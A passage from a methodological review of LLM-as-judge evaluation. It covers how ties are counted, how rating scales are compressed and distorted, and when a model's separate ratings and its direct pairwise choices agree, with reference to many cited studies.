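The gap formula can't show whether ties are real indifference either, because different sets of gaps can produce the same tie rate. A rate of 70% could mean that every pair differs by 0.3w, or that 70% of the pairs have no gap and the rest differ by more than w. Only the second set contains any indifference. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs another measure of the gaps.

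Kim had such a measure for a task in which a model converted images of tables into HTML. A program computed each version's similarity to the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1, and a judge scored each version from 0 to 100. The judge's scores tied for 49.1% of pairs of different versions on one dataset and 37.5% on the other. Among pairs whose measured similarity differed by at least 0.05, they still tied for 42.2% and 23.6%. The tables in these pairs differed in accuracy, so where their scores tied, the judge either couldn't detect the difference or gave it no weight.

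A low tie rate doesn't prove that a judge is good, because noise alone can break ties. Other judges in the same study tied on as few as 6.4% of pairs, but their rankings correlated negatively or hardly at all with measured quality.

### How the treatment of ties changes agreement

Researchers sometimes drop ties instead of giving them half credit or counting them as errors, which can make a judge look much more accurate. Suppose a judge scores 100 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. It scores the better answer higher in 30 pairs, lower in 10, and the same in 60. Its accuracy is 75% if ties are dropped, 60% if they get half credit, and 30% if they count as errors.

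- If the researcher drops the ties, agreement is 30/40, or 75%.
- If a tie counts as half correct, it is (30 + 30)/100, or 60%.
- If a tie counts as an error, it is 30%.

When every pair has a known winner, counting each tie as half correct gives an overall agreement of 0.5 + (1 − t)(a − 0.5), where t is the tie rate and a is the agreement on untied pairs. A higher tie rate therefore moves overall agreement closer to 50%.

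How ties are counted can reverse a comparison between scales. Girrbach and colleagues report how often the scores of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with GPT-4's preferences, first counting ties as wrong and then as right. The other figures can be calculated from these two.

| | Scale 1–5 | Scale 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 50.1% | 61.2% |
| Ties | 42.5% | 27.1% |
| Disagrees | 7.4% | 11.7% |
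| Agreement, ties dropped | 87.1% | 84.0% |
| Agreement, ties count half | 71.4% | 74.8% |

The ten-point scale scores lower than the coarser scale if ties are dropped, but higher if each tie counts as half right. It turned a net 15.4% of pairs from ties into verdicts, and about 72% of the added verdicts were right. That is more than the half credit a tie receives, so the half-credit score rises. But it is less than the coarser scale's 87% accuracy on untied pairs, so the score with ties dropped falls. Dropping ties rewards a judge for giving verdicts only on easy pairs.

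How ties are counted affects comparisons between separate ratings and direct choices even more. On the 7,000 pairs for which Landesberg had both, GPT-5's ratings agreed with the reference labels 75.2% of the time and its direct choices 81.1% when ties were dropped. If each tie counts as half an agreement, the figures are 60.5% and 80.6%, and the gap grows from about 6 points to about 20.

Rank correlations involve the same choice. Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs that two rankings order the same way, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides the result. Tau-a divides by the number of all pairs, including ties, while tau-b uses a smaller divisor when there are ties. Gondara and colleagues give an example with three answers, where a is better than b and b is better than c, and a judge accepts a and b but rejects c. Tau-a is 0.67 and tau-b is 0.82, although the judge's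 verdicts give no basis for choosing between a and b. In their data, accept-or-reject verdicts had the highest tau-b of any format for two of the three judges, and the lowest tau-a for two of the three.

Some older tests of translation metrics counted a metric's ties as errors. Deutsch and colleagues found that, under this rule, breaking ties at random raised the correlation of GPT-3.5's translation scores from −0.34 to about 0.15, even though it added no information about quality.

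Half credit for a tie makes sense when someone has to pick one answer and would flip a coin to break the tie. It makes less sense when the two options may really be equal, because a tie would then be the right answer. Reporting the shares of agreements, disagreements and ties separately avoids this problem and lets readers compute any of the other figures.

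## How language models compress and distort rating scales

Language models use a few scores heavily, and equal differences in latent value don't always produce equal differences in score. Five artefacts contribute to this, and each creates a different pattern in the data.

| Artefact | What happens | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding at the top | Most options get one of the few highest scores | Weak options also score well, and most ties are between high scores |
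| Pull to the middle | Extreme options get less extreme scores | End scores are rare, and errors at both ends point inwards |
| Round numbers | Multiples of 5 or 10 replace the scores around them | Spikes at 80, 85 and 90, with gaps between |
| Curved mapping | Equal differences in value give unequal differences in score | Scores level off as a known quantity, such as money, grows |
| Attachment to digits or directions | The label of a score affects how often the model gives it | Scores change when a researcher relabels or reverses the scale |

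A researcher can detect crowding and rounding from the ratings alone. Detecting a pull toward the middle or a curve in the scale requires outside information about the options, such as human labels or a sum of money. Detecting a bias toward particular scale labels requires a second round of ratings on a different scale.

### Crowding at the top

Girrbach and colleagues had their 12 judge models score the preferred and the rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts. The preferred answers nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, but two judges also gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Depending on the judge, 43% to 69% of pairs tied on a five-point scale and 23% to 48% tied on a ten-point scale. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

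High scores can also be correct, since most of the answers may have been good. Only outside labels can show that a judge is too generous, and even then the cause may not be crowding at the top. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, four small open models graded the relevance of passages from 0 to 3. They rated 45% to 67% of the passages above the human label and only 5% to 12% below it. Their typical mistake was to call an irrelevant passage slightly or moderately relevant, and they rarely gave one the top grade. If most passages deserve a low grade, a pull toward the middle of the scale raises the average, as crowding at the top does.

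### Pull to the middle

A sample with equal numbers of good and bad items separates these two explanations. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) used drawings from a test for cognitive impairment in which people draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Human scorers had graded each drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The sample had 100 drawings for each score except 0, which had 97.

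GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings with a human score of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern more strongly. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings with a human score of 4, but to only 22 of those with a human score of 5. At the top of the scale, its scores preserved neither the order of the drawings nor the distance between them.

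Errors at the ends of a scale can only point inwards, so every inaccurate rater errs towards the middle to some extent. As a baseline, an image model trained on such drawings erred towards the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The difference is statistically clear but modest, and may partly reflect GPT-5's lower overall accuracy.

Essay scoring shows a different problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), three LLM judges graded learners' essays on several criteria. The judges matched the human level only 14% to 30% of the time, while individual human raters matched their colleagues' average 51% of the time. On six of the study's seven sets of texts with graded levels, all three judges scored lower on average than the human raters.

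Lowering every essay's score by one level doesn't compress the scale, because two essays that differed before still differ unless the shift pushes both onto the lowest score. Some of the mismatch on the essays also comes from the labels. Nearly half of the essays (46.8%) lay halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up, which raises the average label by almost a quarter of a level. The low match rate is therefore not evidence that the judges create ties.

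### Round numbers

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found a preference for round numbers in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, where they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score summaries of news articles from 1 to 100. In 64,000 ratings, 90 and 95 were by far the most common scores, other multiples of five had smaller peaks, and the models hardly used the range from 1 to 60.

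A model that rounds to multiples of five and stays between 70 and 100 can give only seven different scores. The newer judges in Gondara and colleagues' study had a similar number of effective levels, 7.0 to 9.9. Landesberg counted about 20 different scores from GPT-5, which would also fit rounding to fives, since the scale from 0 to 100 has 21 multiples of five.

Later evidence from another task suggests that models' preference for round numbers persists but varies with the setting. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examined the percentages that models recommend for different investments. Without web search, 89% to 100% of these percentages were multiples of five, compared with 20% if all whole numbers were equally likely. With web search, the share fell to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 family, but only from 100% to 96% for GPT-4o. Investment plans aren't ratings, and human advisers also like round percentages,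 so these figures can't be applied directly to rating scales.

### A curved mapping from value to score

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how they would feel about winning or losing sums from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Each question described a bet with a 50% chance of winning, or losing, the stated sum. Nine were chat models. The tenth was a base model, which lacks the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Its data came from an earlier round with slightly different prompts.

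The study had three rating conditions:

- In the *separate* condition, each prompt contained one outcome and nothing about the others.
- In the *memory* condition, each prompt again asked about one outcome but also listed the model's previous questions and answers.
- In the *joint* condition, one prompt contained all the outcomes, and the model returned a numbered list of ratings.

All ten models gave separate ratings, and two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, went through all three conditions. Marks and Vollberg ran each chat model 30 times per condition and fitted a curve to its pooled ratings, with one set of parameters for gains and another for losses:

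$$\text{rating} = \pm\,\beta\, x^{\rho}$$

Here x is the sum in pounds, β is the size of the rating for £1, and the exponent ρ sets how the ratings change with the sum. The ratings are proportional to the sum when ρ = 1 and hardly depend on it when ρ is close to 0.

The exponents of the nine chat models ranged from 0.01 to 0.37 for separate ratings. The base model's was about 0.07, which suggests that the curve doesn't come from assistant training alone. GPT-4o mini was the most extreme case. Its fitted curve gives a 20p win a rating of about 46 out of 50, so even a perfect model of its ratings would have almost no room to distinguish larger sums.

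The next table shows how the curve straightened in the two models tested in every condition. The last two columns give the ratings the fitted curves imply for winning £10 and £12.

| Model | Condition | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses | £10 | £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Separate | 0.16 | 0.17 | 38.6 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | Memory | 0.34 | 0.45 | 45.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | Joint | 0.98 | 0.98 | 15.3 | 18.3 |
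| Kimi K2.5 | Separate | 0.20 | 0.17 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Memory | 0.56 | 0.53 | 39.9 | 44.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Joint | 0.96 | 0.87 | 42.0 | 50.0 |

When a model rates £10 and £12 separately, its ratings are only about one point apart. If the model also rounds to multiples of five, ratings that were one point apart before rounding tie about 80% of the time, by the gap formula for coarse scales. A researcher who took such a tie as indifference would conclude that the model doesn't prefer £12 to £10.

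The models' choices contradict that conclusion. Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between a 50:50 gamble and a sure amount. Where both options were gains, or both were losses, about half the sure amounts were within 20% of the gamble's *expected value*, its average payoff. Five models, including GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, took the gamble 94.3% to 99.9% of the time when its expected value was above the sure amount, and 0.2% to 10.0% of the time when it was below. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed the same pattern less consistently. GPT-4o mini took the gamble more than half the time even when its expected value was lower than the sure amount, and Llama 4 Maverick rarely took it. When the two options had the same expected value, most models preferred the sure amount.

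GPT-5 nano's near-equal ratings of different sums can't mean that the sums were nearly equal in value to it, because it belongs to the group that nearly always took the gamble with the higher expected value. If its separate ratings directly measured what it values, a sure gain s would be worth as much as a 50% chance of winning G when s^0.16 is half of G^0.16, which happens when s is about 1.3% of G. For a 50% chance of winning £12, that is 16p, less than the smallest sum in the study, so GPT-5 nano would have refused every gamble in which it could only win or get nothing.

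The ratings may still be sensible, because how happy a sum would make someone is a different question from which sum they would choose. People can also feel about equally happy with £10 and £12 and yet prefer £12. Marks and Vollberg add that every choice presented two outcomes side by side while the separate ratings did not, so the mismatch doesn't prove that models have separate values for feeling and for choosing. Whichever explanation is right, near-equal separate ratings are poor evidence of indifference.

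The reason joint rating straightens the curve is less clear. The joint condition changed the response format as well as the context. The model produced all its ratings in one list, which alone could lead it to spread them out. The memory condition kept one answer per prompt, and its exponents still rose to 0.34–0.56, so having earlier ratings in the context probably explains part of the change. The same pattern appeared in a second study about percentage changes in share prices, where the exponents rose from 0.26–0.43 in separate ratings to 0.52–0.68 with memory and 0.98–0.99 in joint ratings.

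A straight line can also misrepresent how much a model values each sum. In the joint condition, Kimi K2.5's curve for gains reaches 50 at £12, the largest sum in the list. The model may have rated each sum as a proportion of the largest, which produces a straight line regardless of how much it values each sum. Joint ratings therefore show that the model can distinguish the sums, but they are weaker evidence of how much more it values the larger ones.

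### Digits, labels and directions

A model may also be more likely to give certain numbers for reasons unrelated to the option it is rating. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured this by asking five open models for a random whole number within the scale's range and recording the probability of each number. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability, but these models gave some numbers higher probabilities than others, and which numbers these were varied with the model, the task and the range.

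Asato and colleagues then corrected the models' score probabilities, lowering those of numbers that a model produced too often and raising the others. When the random-number prompt included a description of the task, the correction raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The strength of the correction has to be tuned on human-labelled examples, which don't exist for a model's own preferences.

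*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) replaced the scores 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals. GPT-4o changed its score for 16% to 23% of answers, and the much smaller Qwen3 8B for 28% to 40%, but for most judges the overall distribution of scores stayed about the same. GPT-4o favoured the fourth level, and largely continued to do so when that level was labelled "B" or "iv" instead of "4". An apparent bias towards a digit can therefore be a bias towards a position on the scale.

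Some of the changed scores may be noise, which remains even with random sampling turned off. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, measured and accounted for this noise. They had seven judges score answers from five benchmarks twice on a normal scale and once on a reversed one, where 1 meant excellent, then converted the reversed scores back. A judge that followed the score descriptions would give matching scores as often between a normal and a reversed run as between the two normal runs.

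In 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, judges matched their own scores less often when the scale was reversed than when it kept the same direction. For summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated its score 97.7% of the time on the normal scale but matched it only 80.8% of the time after the reversal. GPT-5.4 matched its score about as often after the reversal, 81.9% of the time, but repeated it only 86.2% of the time on the normal scale, so the direction of the scale explains much less of its disagreement. The largest gap was 33 percentage points, for Gemma 4 on a ten-point scale.

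Including negative numbers in a scale can also change ratings. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models rate the political leaning, sentiment or toxicity of texts on 16 scales. The scales differed in their number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they allowed decimals, and whether they included negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved a text's score by about a tenth of the scale on average, and moved roughly 20% of texts between the low, middle and high thirds.

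Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive, especially to negative numbers. This is probably because 0 is the bottom of a scale from 0 to 10 but the middle of one from −5 to +5, so a harmless comment could reasonably get a 0 on both. People respond to such changes too. Jo and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which respondents used the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10, although the verbal labels at the ends were the same.

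### Equal ratings in surveys

Survey researchers call it *non-differentiation* when a respondent gives many items the same rating. Jon Krosnick's *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991) explains it as a way to save effort. A respondent who finds the questions hard or has little motivation picks a reasonable point on the scale for the first item and repeats it for the rest. The equal ratings are then weak evidence that the respondent values the items equally.

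John McCarty and L. J. Shrum tested a remedy in *The Measurement of Personal Values in Survey Research* (2000). Some respondents first picked the most and least important values from a list and then rated all of them. They gave the values more varied ratings than respondents who only rated the list.

Krosnick's explanation doesn't fit separate LLM ratings, because a model that rates each option in a new prompt has no earlier answer to repeat. In Marks and Vollberg's study, the models' ratings were flattest when the models saw no other items, and seeing their earlier answers made the ratings more sensitive to the sums. The remedy of picking the best and worst items first applies better to models, because it also makes the respondent compare the items.

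### Do the remedies work?

More scale points usually reduce ties, but they don't reliably make the ratings better. In Girrbach and colleagues' data, doubling the number of points from five to ten lowered the average tie rate across the 12 judges from about 53% to 36%. If independent ratings had been spread evenly over both scales, the rate would have halved. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores for news summaries had an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.34 on a five-point scale, 0.43 on a ten-point scale and 0.38 on a hundred-point scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed with people most closely overall on a scale from 0 to 5, less on one from 0 to 100, and least on one from 0 to 10. The best number of points evidently depends on the model and the task.

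*Described anchors*, which state what each score means, have a mixed record. All the clock-drawing prompts described all six levels, but scores were still pulled toward the middle. Adding 30 scored example drawings, five per level, raised the share of perfect drawings that GPT-5 gave a 5 from 22% to 52%, but raised the share of unrecognizable ones it gave a 0 only from 35% to 41%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the medical terms from the prompt, in case these made the model cautious, only 5% of the perfect drawings got a 5. Detailed scoring criteria didn't make the models in Jo and colleagues' study less sensitive to the choice of scale.

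Examples can also distort ratings. Li and colleagues found that a reference answer worth 5 points brought the judges' scores closest to human ones, while a reference answer with a lower score pulled several judges towards that score. The risk is greater when a model rates its own preferences, because a researcher who tells it that receiving a kayak is an 8 has supplied part of the preference that the rating was meant to measure.

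*Using both directions of a scale* addresses only the judges' attachment to a scale's direction. In a study by Kim and colleagues, averaging the normal and reversed scores brought the judges closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. Averaging also breaks ties, because the average of two whole-number scores can fall halfway between whole numbers. Some of this benefit could come from averaging any two ratings, and taking the mean of a score distribution has a similar effect.

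*Rating several options together* had by far the largest effect on the curved mapping, but only two models have shown it, for sums of money that they could compare with simple arithmetic. Rating a list of essays or world events together may not have the same effect. Scores in one answer can also influence each other. When GPT-4 scored a summary's coherence and factual consistency in the same answer, Stureborg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the two scores, compared with 0.32 for human raters. Those were two qualities of one text, but the first score in a list of options could affect the later ones in the same way.

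Joint ratings also depend on the other items in the list. If Kimi K2.5 does scale each sum to the largest one, adding a win of £100 would lower the rating of £12 from 50 to about 6 and that of £10 to about 5. The two ratings would again be only about one point apart.

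## Whether derived preferences agree with direct choices

If separate ratings and direct choices measure the same preferences, the model should usually choose the option it rated higher. Published rates of disagreement range from about 2% to nearly 60%, largely because studies differ in what they count as a disagreement.

### Three kinds of consistency

The word "consistent" can refer to three different properties of a model's answers:

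- *Consistency across repeats*: the model gives the same answer when asked the same question again.
- *Consistency within a set of pairs*: the model's preferences over several options fit together, for example without forming a cycle.
- *Agreement between ratings and choices*: the option with the higher separate rating also wins the direct choice.

A model can have any of these three properties without the others. Preferences derived from one round of ratings are always transitive, even if a second round would reverse half of them. None of the three implies accuracy. A judge that always favours the longer text, in both ratings and direct choices, would be perfectly consistent but inaccurate.

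### Noise in ratings and in choices

In Yagubyan's repeated tests of two small OpenAI models as judges, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the question, and these were spread unevenly across questions. The median rate per question was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. The highest rate was 56%. A rate above 50% was possible only because the judges could also answer "tie".

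Turning off random sampling lowered the average rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to technical variation in OpenAI's service. The order of the answers also varied at random between repeats, so position bias may have contributed. *CodeJudgeBench*, which tested 26 models as judges of code, found that all of them were sensitive to changes such as answer order.

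The ratings were also noisy. Repeated ratings of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, so the difference between two single ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.85. GPT-4.1-mini's average ratings of two answers to a question were 0.36 points apart. If the noise is roughly normal and each answer is rated once, the answer with the higher average would receive the higher rating only about 66% of the time.

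This limits how often ratings and choices can agree. Suppose a model prefers x to y, its ratings favour x with probability a, and its direct choice favours x with probability b. If the errors are independent, the two methods disagree with probability

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

With a = 0.66 and b = 0.86, the two measures disagree 38% of the time, even though the underlying preference never changes. A disagreement rate therefore means little without an estimate of the noise in both.

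The ratings probably did reflect some of the differences behind the choices. Averaging fifty ratings of each answer reduces the noise in the difference between two answers to about 0.12 points. If both judges were about equally noisy and valued the two answers in every pair equally, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 0.10 points. The observed average gaps were larger, at 0.19 and 0.36 points. Yagubyan considers them weak evidence of any difference because a significance test found none. But that test measured whether one set of answers scored higher across all 29 questions, so it would also find no difference if each set contained the better answer about half the time.

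### The conflict ratio

In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues measured disagreement with a *conflict ratio*. They took 80 questions from MT-Bench and 500 from ArenaHard, a collection of difficult user requests, and gathered answers from strong and weak models. Judges rated the answers from 1 to 5 and compared them directly, for a total of about 10,800 pairs. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs where one of the following happens:

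- The ratings differ, but the lower-rated answer wins the direct comparison.
- The ratings differ, but the direct comparison is a tie.
- The ratings tie, but the direct comparison has a winner.

The table shows the ratio for printed scores, for an earlier method that multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results, and for the method Wang and colleagues propose.

| Judge | Printed scores | Weighted sum | TrustJudge |
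|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

Wang and colleagues introduce the problem as one of lower-rated answers beating higher-rated ones, so a reader could easily take 23.32% as the rate of such reversals. The ratio also counts ties, however, and these can dominate it. Suppose a judge rates and compares 100 pairs, with these results:

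| | Direct choice has a winner | Direct choice is a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings tie (40 pairs) | 30 | 10 |
| Ratings differ (60 pairs) | 50 agree, 4 reverse | 6 |

The conflict ratio is (30 + 4 + 6)/100, or 40%. But of the 54 pairs where both methods give a winner, only 4, or 7%, have different winners. Three quarters of the conflicts are pairs with equal ratings but a winner in the direct choice, as would be expected if the rating scale were too coarse. In Landesberg's data, where GPT-5's scores tied in 59.8% of pairs and its direct comparisons in 3.9%, the conflict ratio would be at least 56% even if the two methods never gave opposite winners.

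*TrustJudge* reports only the total conflict rate, 23.32%, so the share of those conflicts that are reversals is unknown. Wang and colleagues balanced their data so that every rating level was equally common. If the judge's own scores were spread just as evenly and the paired answers were unrelated, 20% of pairs would tie on a five-point scale, and those ties alone could account for most of the conflicts.

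Position bias also raises the ratio. In the baseline, the judge compares each pair in both orders, and Wang and colleagues record a tie if the two verdicts differ. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore produce a tie on every pair, and every pair with different ratings would count as a conflict.

The same ties affect the measure of consistency within a set, because it counts intransitive ties as contradictions. With Llama-3.1-70B, 15.22% of sets of five answers were inconsistent. A set of five contains ten triples, so the rate for a single triple is much lower, about 1.6% if contradictions were independent.

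### How TrustJudge reduces conflicts

*TrustJudge* changes both the ratings and the direct comparisons. For ratings, the judge scores each answer on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100. The method then averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale. For comparisons, it adds up each verdict's probability across both answer orders instead of recording a tie when the verdicts differ.

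Suppose that with x first, the judge gives x a 0.90 probability of winning, y 0.05 and a tie 0.05. With y first, it gives x 0.40, y 0.50 and a tie 0.10. The most probable verdict is x in the first order and y in the second, so the baseline records a tie. *TrustJudge* adds the probabilities from both orders, which gives 1.30 for x, 0.55 for y and 0.15 for a tie, so it picks x. This change lowered the share of inconsistent sets of five from 15.22% to 4.40%.

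The conflict ratio fell from 23.32% to 14.89%, but the older weighted sum, which also uses the score probabilities, had already lowered it to 15.77%. Most of the reduction therefore comes from using those probabilities.

A lower conflict ratio doesn't necessarily mean that ratings and choices agree more often about the winner. In the example with 100 pairs, if a researcher breaks every rating tie with a coin flip, about 15 of the 30 tied pairs that had a winner in the direct choice now match. The 10 pairs that tied both ways become conflicts, and the other 10 conflicts remain, so the ratio falls from 40% to about 35%. But reversals rise from 4 of 54 pairs (7%) to about 19 of 84 (23%). The mean breaks ties better than a coin flip, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the ratio alone can't show how much.

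The formula that Wang and colleagues print for the new score also seems to contain an error. It applies a softmax, which raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total, to the score probabilities themselves:

$$S = \sum_s s \cdot \frac{e^{p_s}}{\sum_k e^{p_k}}$$

On a five-point scale without rescaling, a judge certain of a 5 would then produce a score of 3.51, and one certain of a 1 would produce 2.49. The formula can also reverse the order of two answers. An answer that always gets a 4 would score 3.26, while one that gets a 3 with probability 0.45 and a 5 with probability 0.55 would score 3.23, although its mean rating is higher, at 4.1.

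The paper's appendix defines the score as an ordinary mean, and the code repository's front page describes Wang and colleagues' method as an expectation over rating probabilities. The softmax was probably meant for the logarithms of the probabilities, where it would only rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Anyone reimplementing the method should check this step in the code first.

### Stable preferences with noisy answers

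Economists have found a similar mismatch in people. Many people choose a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. Some researchers concluded that people have no stable preferences between such bets and instead form preferences when asked. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that choices and prices can differ even when preferences are stable.

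In their model, a lottery is worth a fixed amount y* to a person. Random noise shifts this amount whenever the person chooses or states a price, and the noise can be larger for one task than for the other. If it is normal with a mean of zero, the probabilities of favouring a sure amount y over the lottery are

$$P_{\text{choice}} = \Phi\left(\frac{y-y^*}{\sigma_c}\right), \qquad P_{\text{price}} = \Phi\left(\frac{y-y^*}{\sigma_v}\right)$$

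where σ_c and σ_v are the standard deviations of the noise in choices and in stated prices.

Suppose the lottery is worth $9 to someone and the sure amount is $10. With σ_v = $1 and σ_c = $4, this person prices the lottery below $10 in 84% of cases but chooses the $10 in only 60%. A researcher who expected equal rates would wrongly conclude that the preference had changed.

If noise is symmetric in this model, one person's choices and prices for a given pair of options must favour the same option more than half the time. This need not hold for group averages. Suppose half of a group favours the sure amount in 95% of choices and 55% of prices, and the other half favours it in 45% of choices and 5% of prices. The condition holds for each person, but the group averages are 70% for choices and 30% for prices. Assuming that noise is unrelated to preferences would rule out this example, but the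 two averages could still differ.

Experiments with people rarely include enough repeats to apply the limit to individuals. With a language model, a researcher can ask about the same pair hundreds of times in each format. If one option gets the higher rating in a clear majority of independent rating pairs, but the other is chosen in a clear majority of order-balanced choices, symmetric noise can't explain the result. But the noise may not be symmetric near the end of a scale, where errors can only move ratings inwards.

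O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments on people. Even under their strictest assumptions, only 20% of those experiments differed from the predictions for stable preferences by more than chance would explain. Among 424 newer experiments, which recorded choices and prices from the same people, the share was 12%.

A more powerful analysis of the newer data, which used the link between each person's choices and prices, instead rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The rejections could also mean that the analysis was wrong to assume normal distributions. If that assumption was right, noise explains some of the mismatch but leaves much of it unexplained.

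### Judgments in dollars

A test with amounts of money can avoid most ties, and averaging repeated answers reduces the noise. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, short descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They asked two kinds of questions, 15 times each:

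- *Separate value*: what is the most this person would pay for this item?
- *Direct comparison*: given two items with their prices, how much would the second price have to change for the person to be indifferent between them?

Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for flight A, which costs $350, and up to $460 for flight B, which costs $430. A is then worth $50 more than its price and B $30 more, so B would have to be $20 cheaper to match A. If the model estimates in the direct comparison that B could cost $10 more and still match A, the comparison favours B even though the separate values favour A.

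Each model faced 48 such tests. The separate values and the direct comparison differed by more than sampling noise in 41.7% to 87.5% of them, depending on the model, compared with about 5% expected by chance. They clearly favoured different offers in only 2.1% to 12.5%. This second count is conservative because Ford and colleagues required both estimates to differ reliably from zero. Still, the two methods disagreed far more often about the size of a preference than about its direction.

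The number of detected differences is a poor way to rank the models, because noisy answers make differences harder to detect and can make an erratic model look more consistent than a steady one. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest detected differences, yet its answers about hotels fitted a single set of values worse than any other model's did, with a typical error of 44.9% of the average price.

Direct comparisons didn't always agree with each other either. Ford and colleagues compared the answer for two offers with the sum of the answers for the first offer against an intermediate one and the intermediate one against the second. The results differed reliably in 6.2% to 68.8% of cases, though they favoured different offers in at most 4.2%. The separate values are therefore not always the cause when derived preferences disagree with direct comparisons.

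The study has some limits as a test of derived preferences. The models answered for a described person, not for themselves, and they named a price change instead of choosing an offer. The test also assumes that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget.

### Which format to trust

When ratings and choices disagree, one view is that direct comparison recovers detail that separate ratings lose, while the opposing view is that it magnifies differences that shouldn't matter.

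In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open models rate political texts from 1 to 9 and also compare them in pairs. Human coders had compared pairs of texts for fear of immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements, or grandstanding in congressional hearings. A Bradley-Terry model turned the human comparisons into reference scores.

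Comparisons ranked the texts better than printed ratings, which bunched on a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. But when Licht and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, ratings generally matched or beat comparisons. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-72B, the largest model, with five worked examples in each prompt.

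| Texts | Rank correlation, mean ratings | Rank correlation, comparisons | Error, mean ratings | Error, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Negative advertisements | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The ratings ordered the texts better, while the comparisons came closer to the reference scores on two of the three topics. The closer match may be partly due to the method, because the comparison scores and the reference scores were both computed with a Bradley-Terry model. The score distribution already seems to contain much of the detail that comparisons recover.

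People's ratings and comparisons don't agree perfectly either. The rank correlation between expert ratings and scores from other people's comparisons was 0.77 for fear of immigration and 0.85 for the advertisements, so complete agreement would be too strict a standard for a language model.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) argue against comparisons in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They wrote 400 requests with three formatting rules each, such as using exactly three paragraphs, and used a program to check which answers followed the rules. They then had GPT-4 rewrite answers to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open models judged the original and rewritten answers after being told to consider only the formatting.

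Both versions followed every rule, so a tie was the right answer. The separate ratings tied in 84.6% to 93.2% of pairs, depending on the judge, but the direct comparisons tied in only 2.4% to 7.3%. The judges were allowed to choose "tie" but often picked the rewritten answer instead.

High tie rates alone don't show that the ratings were right. All the answers deserved top marks, so even a very coarse scale would have produced ties. Tripathi and colleagues describe their ratings as means over token probabilities, which almost never tie exactly, so they presumably counted ties using whole-number scores.

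In a further test that addresses this objection, Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all the rules with one that broke one, two or three. Both comparisons and ratings could identify the better answer, especially when the other broke several rules. When the worse answer also sounded assertive, the comparisons became much less accurate, particularly with one or two broken rules, while the ratings hardly changed. This could not have happened if the rating scale were too coarse to register broken rules.

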